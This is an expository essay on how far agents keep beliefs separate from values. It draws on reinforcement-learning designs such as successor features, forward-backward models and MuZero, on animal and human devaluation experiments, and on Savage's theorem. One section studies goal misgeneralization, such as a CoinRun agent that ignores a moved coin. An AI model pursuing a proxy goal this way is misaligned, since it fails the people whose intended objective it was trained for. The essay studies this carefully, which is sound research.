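Several readers of Millidge's essay objected that the orthogonality thesis had always been about which agents are possible, so the difficulty of switching goals doesn't count against it. Millidge agreed that his property needed another name and suggested "well factoredness". The objection doesn't affect his argument about that difficulty. In his view, complete separation of beliefs and values is one end of a trade-off, and both people and trained networks fall somewhere along it.

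Where they fall depends on how many goals they have to serve. If each action in the world with 1,000 states and four actions can lead to at most three states, a world model needs 12,000 probabilities, and each goal adds 1,000 scores, one per state. Without a model, each goal needs its own table of 4,000 Q-values. The two designs need equal storage at four goals, and the one with a world model needs less for any larger number. It takes longer to use because the agent has to plan, but the saving in storage suggests that training on many tasks could push a network towards separating facts from goals, even if nobody designed it to.

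### Could training on many tasks restore the separation?

One reader of Millidge's essay suggested that large pretrained models already have a limited form of run-time orthogonality, because they can pursue any goal that would be plausible given their training data. A mathematical result lends this some support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal as an input, along with the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. They assume that for every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that anyone with access to the agent's policy can then calculate each transition probability P with an error of at most

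√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle 51 sub-goals, a probability of 0.5 can be recovered to within about 0.11. With 501 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.03. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state, agents that act partly at random and less general agents.

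The result doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. This fits the example of A and B, who make only a single choice.

A policy can encode the odds without the network having a separate world model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the information is there, not whether the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also applies to an enormous table with a separate row of actions for every goal. That table would encode the odds across thousands of rows, and an engineer who wanted to change one probability would have to rewrite every row it affects. A network of realistic size can't store such a table, so it has to share information between goals, and a world model would be an efficient way to do that. This is a reason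 to look for one inside trained networks, where some researchers have found signs of planning.

A user can also change such an agent's goal more easily than what it has learned about the world. The goal is an input, so changing it doesn't require retraining, at least within the range of goals the agent can handle. If the agent trained in only one world, the facts about that world are in its weights, and giving it a different goal won't correct them.

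Giving the network more inputs can remove this imbalance. Suppose engineers train one network on thousands of two-door rooms, with a sign on the right door showing the probability of water and a gauge showing the agent's current score for water. To do well, the network must go right whenever the probability times the score exceeds 4. It can then tell A from B, because A's inputs are 0.5 and 10 while B's are 1 and 5. When the sign changes to 0.6, it can keep A on the right and send B to the left. It does this in a single pass, without search, so it is still an amortized policy. But the odds of finding food and the score for food never varied in training and never appeared as inputs. The network has learned only that the left door is worth 4, so if someone tells it that food is now less likely, it will have the same difficulty that A and B had with water.

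## Designs that keep belief and values partly apart

Several designs give an agent some of a planner's flexibility without its search by storing something between a world model and a table of Q-values. Depending on the design, the agent can handle a new reward, a change in how the world works, or both without relearning.

### Predicting the future first and scoring it afterwards

A Q-value adds up the rewards an agent will collect, moment by moment. If each reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the same total comes from counting how often the agent will visit each state and multiplying by what a visit is worth:

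Q(s, a) = Σ over x of M(x | s, a) · r(x), where M(x | s, a) = Σ over t of γᵗ · P(sₜ₊₁ = x | s, a, π).

Here M is the expected number of visits to state x, with later visits discounted, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) trace this table of visits, called the *successor representation*, to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan. An agent can learn M much as a Q-learner learns Q, except that it counts visits instead of rewards. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the Bellman-like equation M obeys, M = P + γ P_π M. The visits that follow an action are the visit to the next state plus, at a discount, the visits that follow from there under π.

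When there are too many states to track individually, the agent can describe each one by a short list of features φ(x), such as the amounts of water and salt it contains. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(x) = φ(x) · w, then Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w, where ψ is the discounted total of each feature the agent expects to encounter. These totals, called *successor features*, contain the agent's predictions, while the weights w contain its values.

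For a single choice, this separates belief from value completely, which solves the problem for agents A and B, whose Q-tables were identical. Each now stores its prediction for water separately from its weight, so when given the new probability, it can replace the prediction and choose as the planners did.

It breaks down when one choice leads to another. Suppose the right-hand door opens onto a room where the agent can take either water, worth 10, or salt, worth 2, and the left-hand door gives a reward of 4. The agent has learned to take the water, so it predicts one helping of water and no salt if it goes right. Ignoring discounting, the right-hand door scores 1 × 10 + 0 × 2 = 10. If the value of water falls to 3, that door scores 3 and the agent correctly goes left, without any new experience. But if water becomes worth 0 and salt 8, the agent's stored prediction is still water and no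 salt, so the right-hand door scores 1 × 0 + 0 × 8 = 0. The agent goes left for 4, while a planner would go right and get 8.

The zero for salt records only that this agent, with its old values, would leave the salt alone; it is not a fact about the room. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes M as "reward-agnostic", which is accurate for a fixed policy, since no reward appears in the formula. But the policy was trained on a reward, and the predictions depend on the policy. If the agent were put inside the room, it would choose the salt at once, because there it has a separate prediction for taking salt. A few trips through the door would then correct the earlier prediction, but the agent may never make them because its scores favor going left.

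Changes in the world cause more trouble. If the tap in the right-hand room starts to fail half the time, a planner edits one probability. The successor agent has to lower its prediction for turning the tap, for entering the room and for every earlier choice that leads there. (Experimenters have looked for the same asymmetry in people.)

One remedy for the salt problem is to store predictions for several policies. An agent that also had predictions for a salt-taking policy would score the right-hand door at 0 under one policy and 8 under the other, use the higher score and go right. This works only if the agent already has predictions for a policy that does roughly what the new reward requires.

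### Giving the policy its goal as an input

Another way to cover many goals is to train one network that receives the goal along with its observations. Zhu writes such a policy as π(a | h, g), where h is the history and g is the task. The user supplies the task, but the agent must work out which environment it is in.

The notation specifies the network's inputs and outputs but not its internal organization. One network might learn a single map of a house and use it for every destination. Another might learn a separate set of reflexes for each destination and use the goal input to switch between them. In a house that never changes, the two could behave identically. To tell them apart, an engineer could close a corridor, retrain both networks only on trips to the kitchen, and then send them to the bedroom. The network with one map would tend to take the new detour, while the one with separate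 reflexes would head for the closed corridor. Richens and colleagues' theorem would not distinguish them beforehand.

The format of the input also limits which goals a user can express. If a network accepts only a target state, the user cannot specify that water is worth 3 and salt 8.

Serving many goals with one network can also reduce performance. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) tested agents on 50 poses that a simulated human body had to reach. Agents trained from scratch for one pose each succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and the best goal-conditioned agent 44 per cent. Much of that gap may be unrelated to fusion. Each single-pose agent had a whole training run for its pose, and the paper suggests that also learning from human motions biased the goal-conditioned agents' behaviour.

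### New rewards without new training

*Zero-shot reinforcement learning* combines successor features with a policy that takes its task as an input. The agent first learns from exploration or recorded experience, without task rewards. When a user later supplies a reward function, the agent selects a suitable policy from a family it has already learned. Researchers call such agents *behavioral foundation models*.

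The best-known method uses *forward-backward representations*. A list of numbers z identifies each policy in the family, π_z. Two networks, F and B, approximate the visits that this policy will make:

M(x | s, a, π_z) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(x) · ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is how often state x occurs in the training data. Putting this into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = Σ over x of ρ(x) · B(x) · r(x).

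The reward enters only through z_r, which the agent can compute by averaging B(x) · r(x) over its data. During training, the method draws many values of z at random and trains π_z to choose the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. At test time, the agent sets z to z_r and acts. In the salt example, the new scores change z, and F then predicts that the policy for the new z would take the salt. An ideal version of the method would therefore score the right-hand door at 8.

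Real versions fall short of this. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control* trained one on its own practice and about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings, then gave it 45 reward functions for movements such as crawling and raising the arms. On average it performed 61 per cent as well as an agent retrained from scratch for each reward, and a larger version reached 72 per cent. A planner with access to the true dynamics scored about 18 per cent more than the smaller version but needed at least 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of movement. The zero-shot agent needed 12 seconds, including the time to work out z. It struggled with movements unlike the recordings, such as those on the ground.

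Some of the shortfall comes from translating the reward into z, usually with a least-squares fit that minimizes the average error over all states. If a task rewards one state in a thousand, the fit can have a low average error and still be wrong about that state. Tu and colleagues adjusted z to keep high-reward states ranked above low-reward ones, without changing the networks. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, average success with forward-backward representations rose from 40.8 to 44.8 per cent. With another set of features it rose from 31.1 to 39.1 per cent, slightly above the 37.7 per cent of a goal-conditioned agent built on the same features. Success varied widely by task, with the forward-backward agent succeeding in 88.8 per cent of attempts at one maze task and 3.1 per cent at a task with two cubes.

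Better fitting cannot remove every error, because z has a limited length. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. In the world with 1,000 states and four actions, that means 4,000 numbers. With fewer, the predicted values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Those rewards may not be ones anybody would want, but a user can't assume that a new reward is safe because earlier ones worked.

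Training is itself circular, since F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F. Zheng and colleagues found that the method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps in a world of only three states. They removed the circularity by predicting visits for the fixed policy that had gathered the data, then choosing the best action according to those predictions. This version settled on the right predictions within 40,000 steps and outperformed the original by a factor of 1.4 on average across ten benchmark domains. However, it brings back a milder form of the salt problem. If the data came from an agent that took water and salt equally often, the right-hand door would score 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, which only ties with the left. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may be suboptimal when a task needs more than one round of improvement. Their benchmark gains suggest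 that many tasks need only one round, or that more stable predictions make up for the missing rounds.

The user also has to state the reward in a usable form. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that the standard methods expect a set of states labeled with their rewards. If the reward exists only as a person's reactions, the agent has to act and see what the person approves of before it can work out z.

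### When the world changes instead

This flexibility applies only to rewards. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a behavioral foundation model as serving any reward "for a given dynamical system", so the definition holds the world fixed. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the world varies by training agents on data from 30 mazes with different walls, without telling the agents which maze they were in. The ordinary forward-backward agent averaged its predictions over all the mazes and did no better than an agent that moved at random, even in mazes from its training data. If a door is on the left in one maze and on the right in another, an agent that acts on the averaged prediction can run into a wall.

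To solve this, they gave F another input, a summary of how the present world behaves. A separate network computes the summary from a short stretch of experience without rewards. The best version, which also kept the policies for different worlds apart, scored 0.88 in the training mazes and 0.55 in 20 new ones, compared with 0.20 and 0.10 for the ordinary agent. For a simulated four-legged walker in wind, the summaries formed a circle that matched the wind's direction, including four directions absent from training.

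Bobrin and colleagues also tested an agent that was given a label for each training maze. It scored 0.92 in those mazes and 0.08 in new ones. Unlike a label, which only identifies a world the agent has already learned, the inferred summary can relate a new world to familiar ones. With both z and the summary as inputs, the agent resembles the network that gets the odds from a sign and the score from a gauge. An engineer can vary either input, but only over roughly the range that training covered, and Bobrin and colleagues tested few kinds of change.

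### MuZero's model of what matters for reward

MuZero seems to keep belief in a separate part, because it searches a learned model each time it acts, but the way it learns that model makes the separation less clear. It has three networks. The first turns the current observation into a list of numbers called the *latent state*. The second takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a reward. The third takes a latent state and returns a value and move probabilities, which guide a search like AlphaZero's.

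In training, MuZero runs its model forward several steps along a recorded game and compares the results with three targets, which He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) describe in *What model does MuZero learn?*. The predicted rewards should match the real ones, the move probabilities should match the search's choices, and the values should match the rewards that followed plus a later search estimate. The model isn't trained to predict the next observation, so nothing in training pushes it to represent features of the world that never affect reward, value or choice.

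Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of such models. For a policy π and a function v that scores states, the Bellman operator T works out one step of the Bellman equation, with π choosing the action:

T[v](s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ].

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and functions if they produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in the set, even if they differ in other ways.

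At the original doors, going right is worth 5 on average because the agent finds water half the time. A model in which the right-hand door always leads to food, which scores 5, gives the same value. The two models are value equivalent for this scoring function, so a planner could use the false one without ever making a worse choice. If water then becomes worthless, the true model gives 0 for the right-hand door, and the agent goes left for 4. The false model still gives 5, because what looks like a belief about where the door leads also encodes the old values.

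Requiring the model to be right about more scoring functions removes such errors. If training had also included a function with water at 0, the false model would have failed. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions narrows the set of acceptable models until only the true one remains, provided it was available. In the world with 1,000 states and four actions, however, knowing the right answers for ten independent functions and every action can leave about 99 per cent of the freedom in the transition probabilities. Determining all the probabilities takes 1,000 functions.

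An incomplete model can be the better choice when model size is limited. Grimm and colleagues limited the size of their models in several small tasks and compared training for value equivalence with training to predict the next state. The value-equivalent models produced better policies, especially under tight limits, because they used their capacity for distinctions that affected the outcome. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero does well partly because its training involves many policies and functions, which would make its model more accurate.

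He and colleagues tested the accuracy of MuZero's learned model by training 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the video game Breakout. The model's estimates became less accurate as the policy being evaluated moved away from the ones that had gathered the data. Search still helped, and throughout training MuZero performed better with it than with its move probabilities alone. He and colleagues attribute part of this benefit to the move probabilities, which steer the search towards actions that the model predicts well. A new reward would often call for other actions, which the model may predict less well.

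MuZero plans at run time but does not cleanly separate beliefs from values. One network predicts both what happens next and how much reward it brings. An engineer could attach a new reward predictor to the latent states, but those states may not record whether a room contains salt if salt never mattered during training.

### Could goals determine the states themselves?

The designs so far start with a fixed list of states and then score them, even if the agent represents only some of the states' features. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that for people and animals this list depends on the goal. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept because those things serve the same purpose. For example, someone who wants a drink counts various objects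 as cups because he or she can drink from any of them.

In the formal version, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions with equal rank form one *telic state*, from the Greek for "end". Suppose six routes lead from home to a park. For someone who only wants to get there, all six belong to one state. If the same person also wants coffee, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't, so the person's representation of the routes changes along with the goal.

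The proposal fits MuZero, whose latent states need only preserve distinctions that affect reward or choice, but it still relies on a belief that is separate from the agent's goals. To regroup the routes when coffee becomes desirable, the person must already know which ones pass the café, and the single state "gets to the park" doesn't contain that fact. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has this knowledge in a fixed model of its environment, which gives the probability of each observation whatever the goal. That model is a belief in the ordinary sense, and the goal-dependent states depend on it. An agent that kept only those states would have to explore the routes again when its goal changed.

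As evidence, Amir and colleagues cite findings that some brain regions carry information about both value and the layout of a task. The two kinds of information can be decoded from the same place, but an animal might still be able to change one without the other. The paper's more specific predictions, including faster learning on tasks with long sequences and rare rewards, are still speculative.

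The table compares what each design can absorb without relearning. An explicit planner with a complete world model could absorb both kinds of change.

| Design | New reward | Changed world | Where beliefs and values stay mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features for one policy | Yes, if the best later choices stay the same | Only by correcting every prediction the change affects | Predictions assume the old policy |
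| Goal-conditioned policy | Yes, for goals of the kind used in training | Only if training included similar changes and the history reveals them | Possibly throughout the network; the interface doesn't settle it |
| Forward-backward representations | Yes, approximately | No | Each prediction assumes a policy and averages over the training worlds |
| The same, with an inferred summary of the world (Bobrin and colleagues) | Yes, approximately | Partly, for changes similar to those in training | Predictions still assume a policy |
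| MuZero | No | No | The model need only preserve what affects reward, value or choice |
| Goal-dependent states (Amir and colleagues; a proposal) | Only if the agent also keeps a more detailed model | Not addressed; the theory holds the environment fixed | The goal determines which experiences count as the same state |

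## Experiments that change only the reward or only the world

The designs in the table differ in whether they can adjust to a new reward, a changed world or both. An experimenter can therefore get evidence about which design an animal, a person or a network resembles by changing only the reward or only the world and seeing whether behaviour adjusts. The subject must have no chance to practise after the change, because even a Q-learner will stop choosing the right-hand door after enough poorly rewarded trips.

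### Making a rat dislike its reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, changed only the value of a food. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. One group then learned to dislike the food it had worked for, and a control group learned to dislike the free food. In the test the lever produced nothing, so pressing it couldn't teach the rats that its food now tasted bad. The rats that disliked the lever's food still pressed less than the control group. Both groups had worked for food and acquired about equally strong aversions, so the difference must have come from what the rats knew about the lever. The result was the same whether the rats got the two foods on separate days or alternately within a session.

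Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), a rat adjusts only if it knows what the lever produces and can use its current liking for that food to decide whether to press. A rat that had stored only a Q-value for the lever would have pressed as much as before. The experiment therefore shows that rats store a prediction of the food separately from its value. It doesn't show that they search a full model of the world, because a rat with successor features would also have pressed less.

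Animals may also have to learn a reward's new value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half the rats were injected straight afterwards with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. The other half were injected six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test cut back on the first action too. So an aversion can affect what a rat does close to the reward while its earlier actions still depend on the old value. The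 evidence conflicts, since Robert Rescorla found that rats adjusted without a second taste.

### Long practice and habits

On the usual account, which de Wit and colleagues summarize, rats moderately trained to press a lever for food press less after the food is devalued, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. Researchers call the persistent pressing a habit and attribute it to a shift from a goal-directed system to one that links the sight of the lever directly to the press. If so, a rat begins with something like a planner and gradually amortizes it.

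Dickinson argued that a habit forms when a rat no longer experiences how its rewards vary with its pressing, so practice alone may not be the cause. A rat that always presses at the same high rate never finds out what happens when it presses less. Even brief training can produce a habit if how much food the rat gets depends only weakly on how much it presses.

Other experiments further complicate the usual account. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats working for alcohol still adjusted their behavior after at least 100 sessions. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* compared five rats working for sugar solution with five working for grain pellets, and only the sugar group became insensitive to devaluation. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes learning that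 starts out insensitive to devaluation.

In people, long training has mostly failed to produce habits. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had trained for three days adjusted less when a reward lost its value than people who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues failed in five attempts to produce an effect of this kind. In one attempt, people pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos, about 1,900 times on average in the one-day group and 8,600 times in the three-day group. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. In a test without snacks, pressing for the unwanted snack fell by 0.24 presses per second in the one-day group and 0.40 in the three-day group. Pressing for the other snack rose by about 0.4 in both groups. The data were about four times as likely if the extra training had no effect as if it had one.

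A parallel experiment in the Netherlands also found no effect on behaviour, although the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". An action can apparently feel automatic and still depend on its outcome. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike in the 2009 study, they reminded people every day that they didn't have to press for snacks they no longer wanted, which might have helped the three-day group.

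When a subject keeps working for something it no longer wants, a devaluation experiment alone can't show whether the cause is a strong habit or weak planning.

### The two-step task

Devaluation yields only a few measurements per subject. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that tests for planning on every trial. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols. Their choice took them to one of two coloured screens, where they chose between two more symbols for a chance of winning money. Each first symbol led to its usual screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent. These odds stayed fixed, while the chances of winning on each screen drifted.

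Suppose symbol A leads to the pink screen 70% of the time and the blue screen 30% of the time, and symbol B does the reverse. Someone chooses A, lands on blue, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before a win. A planner becomes more likely to switch to B, because it now values blue more and B leads there more often. If its estimate for blue rises by 0.1, its estimate for A rises by 0.03 and its estimate for B by 0.07.

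People's choices showed both patterns. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, and the median weight was 39 per cent for planning and 61 per cent for model-free learning. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to model-free learning, reflected both kinds of prediction, in proportions that matched people's choices.

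A learner can produce the planner's pattern without planning. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated an agent that treats the previous trial as a cue and uses ordinary model-free learning to pick up rules such as "after a win on blue, choose B". These rules work because B usually leads to blue throughout the experiment, and the standard analyses classify the agent as a planner. Like the network at the doors that reads the odds from a sign, the agent responds to a change in one of its inputs. Although each particular win in the two-step task happens only once, participants get a lot of practice at responding to wins in general, which may be enough to learn such rules. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that occasionally reverses which choice leads where, so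 that the fixed rules stop working but a planner can update its model.

The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise found no advantage for planning. A low planning weight could therefore mean that people can plan but don't find it worth the effort. Akam and colleagues also simulated a simpler version with larger differences between good and bad options, in which the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

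Someone who plans with a mistaken model can look partly model-free. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated planners that wrongly believed one of the first symbols was unlucky and would halve the value of whatever came next. The standard analysis found a model-free component in their choices, although there was none. Feher da Silva and Hare then gave people a story about a magic carpet or a spaceship that explained the rare transitions. The median planning weights were 0.76 and 0.79, compared with 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. Their later paper, *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, reports that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways.

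Better instructions may not remove the model-free component. When 59 other people heard the magic-carpet story, their choices again showed a mixture of model-free choice and planning, and excluding those who failed questions about the task made little difference. People who get no explanation seem to plan even less. According to Neuroscience News' *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems?*, of 200 people who had to work the task out from experience, only a small minority developed a planning strategy.

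### New rewards compared with new routes

The original two-step task changes the rewards and keeps the transitions fixed, so it can't show how well people cope when the transitions change. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) compared changes in reward with changes in transitions.

Suppose a woman learns that the left-hand door leads through a red room to a box containing £10, and the right-hand door leads through a blue room to a box containing £1. The experimenter then takes her straight to the coloured rooms, bypassing the doors. In one version, the experimenter has swapped the contents of the boxes. In the other, the experimenter has swapped the corridors instead, so the red room now leads to the £1 box. Either way, she should choose the right-hand door next time, though she has had no practice at choosing it since the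 change.

A planner would switch doors in both versions, and a Q-learner would switch in neither. An agent with a successor representation, the stored table of expected visits, would switch only when the contents changed. It would not switch when the corridors changed, because its stored prediction for the left door would still include the £10 box.

In two studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to new rewards than to new transitions. They conclude that people store predictions of which states will follow, which makes their choices "semi-flexible". An ideal planner would adjust equally well to both changes, though a real one might not if new transitions were harder to learn or remember than new rewards.

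People who do adjust may not be planning when they choose. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* discusses evidence that people replay earlier experiences between the change and the test and use them to update their evaluations. They may only have to look up the answer by the time of the test, like the Q-learner that keeps its cards. But they can update their evaluations this way only if their memories keep rewards separate from facts. Adjusting without practice is therefore better evidence that a subject stores facts and rewards separately than that it plans when it chooses.

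### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the world of a trained agent. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

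In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In CoinRun, *capability* misgeneralization would mean getting stuck or running into enemies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the CoinRun agent as having learned the wrong goal, "go to the end of the level".

But an agent that wanted coins and was convinced they were always at the far end would run there too. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. Such an agent would have the right goal but a false belief.

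Moving the coin can't show which description is correct. Let p be the agent's probability that running right leads to a coin, u its score for the coin and v its score for reaching the end. The expected score for running right is p × u + v. An agent with p = 1, u = 10 and v = 0 gets a total of 10, and so does one with u = 0 and v = 10, whatever its p. Both would behave perfectly in training. When the coin appears somewhere else, the first agent can lower p only if it has learned to look for the coin, which training never required.

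Devaluation would distinguish between the two descriptions. If coins became worthless, an agent that fits the first description should lose interest in the far end, while one that fits the second should keep running there. Adams and Dickinson could devalue food for rats because how much a rat likes a food can change without new practice at the lever. The CoinRun agent has no input or component that represents the value of a coin, so an experimenter who wants to change that value has to retrain the network.

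The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues propose doesn't resolve the question either. It compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour τ in the new situation:

p_agt(τ) = Σ over R of P(τ | R) · P(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ over d of P(τ | d) · P(d).

Here R ranges over reward functions that the agent might be pursuing, and d over fixed policies with no particular goal. If the agent earns little reward but p_agt is larger, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, this method correctly gave a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed to a policy that went to the goal's old position. It gave 0.07 to a policy that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The candidate explanations differ only in their goals, and none includes a false belief, so the method would describe an agent that seeks the coin but is mistaken as one with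 a different goal.

Langosco and colleagues then ruled out some explanations by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. An agent that wanted to reach the wall, or expected to find a coin beside it, should have stopped or turned back. This leaves a simple tendency to move right, or perhaps a belief that the coin is always further on.

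They also examined the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy continued past the wall. The critic and the policy had learned from the same rewards but favoured different places, so even understanding the critic perfectly would not have revealed the policy's goal.

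Another of their games has the same ambiguity. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest brings a reward. After training with twice as many chests as keys, the agent was tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It may have come to value keys, or it may have valued only chests and still expected keys to be scarce. Occasionally, though, it spent the rest of a game trying to collect the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory, which a mistaken belief about scarcity doesn't explain.

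### What follow-up work adds

More varied training largely fixes the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins throughout it. These results show that such a network can learn to find coins and head for them, but not what was wrong with the original agent, because varied training could have corrected its beliefs, its values or both.

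*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalized to the correct goal, the coin, when it kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there. From those levels, the agent could learn that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which of them earns the reward. Its preference for the coin must therefore have come partly from how the algorithm chooses between goals that fit the training rewards equally well.

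*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a game in which a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that usually sits on a dish. To produce a clearer case of misgeneralization, the designers encoded the dish redundantly in the agent's observations, which encourages the agent to rely on the dish's position. Although the reward was always for the cheese, making the dish easier to perceive influenced which object the agent learned to pursue. For a planner with a fixed utility function, better information about the dish would not make the dish more desirable.

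The remedy in the title, minimax regret, means training a policy to minimize its largest shortfall from the best achievable result in any level. Ordinary training maximizes the average result, so, as with the red rooms, it gives little weight to rare levels where the cheese and the dish are apart.

A wrong target is easier to trace to a false belief in agents with more separate parts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that propose targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. If an estimate is wrong, the agent may favour a target it should have rejected, and an observer who sees only its behaviour could conclude that it has the wrong goal. An engineer can test the part that makes these estimates and retrain only that part. The CoinRun agent has no such part, so retraining has to change the whole policy.

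## What a policy reveals about the beliefs and values behind it

Moving a coin or making a rat dislike its food shows how an agent responds to one change. Even if an observer knew what an agent would choose in every possible situation, many combinations of beliefs and values would still fit those choices, just as going right fitted both agent A and agent B. To narrow them down, the observer has to assume something about the agent, such as what it is trying to do or how good it is at doing it.

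### Savage's theorem

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which an agent's choices determine both its probabilities and its utilities. A *state* is a way the world might be, and an *act* is an option described by what the agent gets in each state. The agent must rank all possible acts consistently. When two acts have the same result in some states, those states can't affect which act it prefers. It has to rank prizes in the same order in every state. If it would rather bet on one event than another, it must still prefer that bet when the prize changes.

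Savage proved that an agent that meets these and a few more technical conditions chooses as if it assigned a probability to each event and a utility to each outcome, and took the act with the highest expected utility. The agent's choices determine the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. An older theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, described in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), derives utilities from choices between lotteries with known odds, whereas Savage's theorem derives the probabilities as well.

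The probabilities are unique only if a prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose a hiker thinks tomorrow is equally likely to be hot or cool, and that a bottle of water is worth 8 to her on a hot day and 4 on a cool one. She can choose between a voucher for a bottle if the day is hot and a voucher for a bottle if it is cool. They are worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 and 0.5 × 4 = 2 to her, so she takes the first. An observer who sees that she would give up twice as much for it, and assumes that water is always worth the same to her, will conclude that she thinks a hot day is twice as likely as a cool one.

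The same trick works for any agent. Choose a positive number k(s) for each state, multiply the state's probability by it, and divide every utility in that state by it:

P′(s) = k(s) · P(s) / K and u′(x, s) = u(x, s) / k(s), where K = Σ over s of k(s) · P(s).

Dividing by K makes the new probabilities add up to 1. k(s) cancels in the expected utility of any act, leaving the old total divided by K. Since K is the same for every act, the ranking of acts doesn't change. For the hiker, setting k to 4 for hot and 2 for cool gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, with water worth 2 in either weather.

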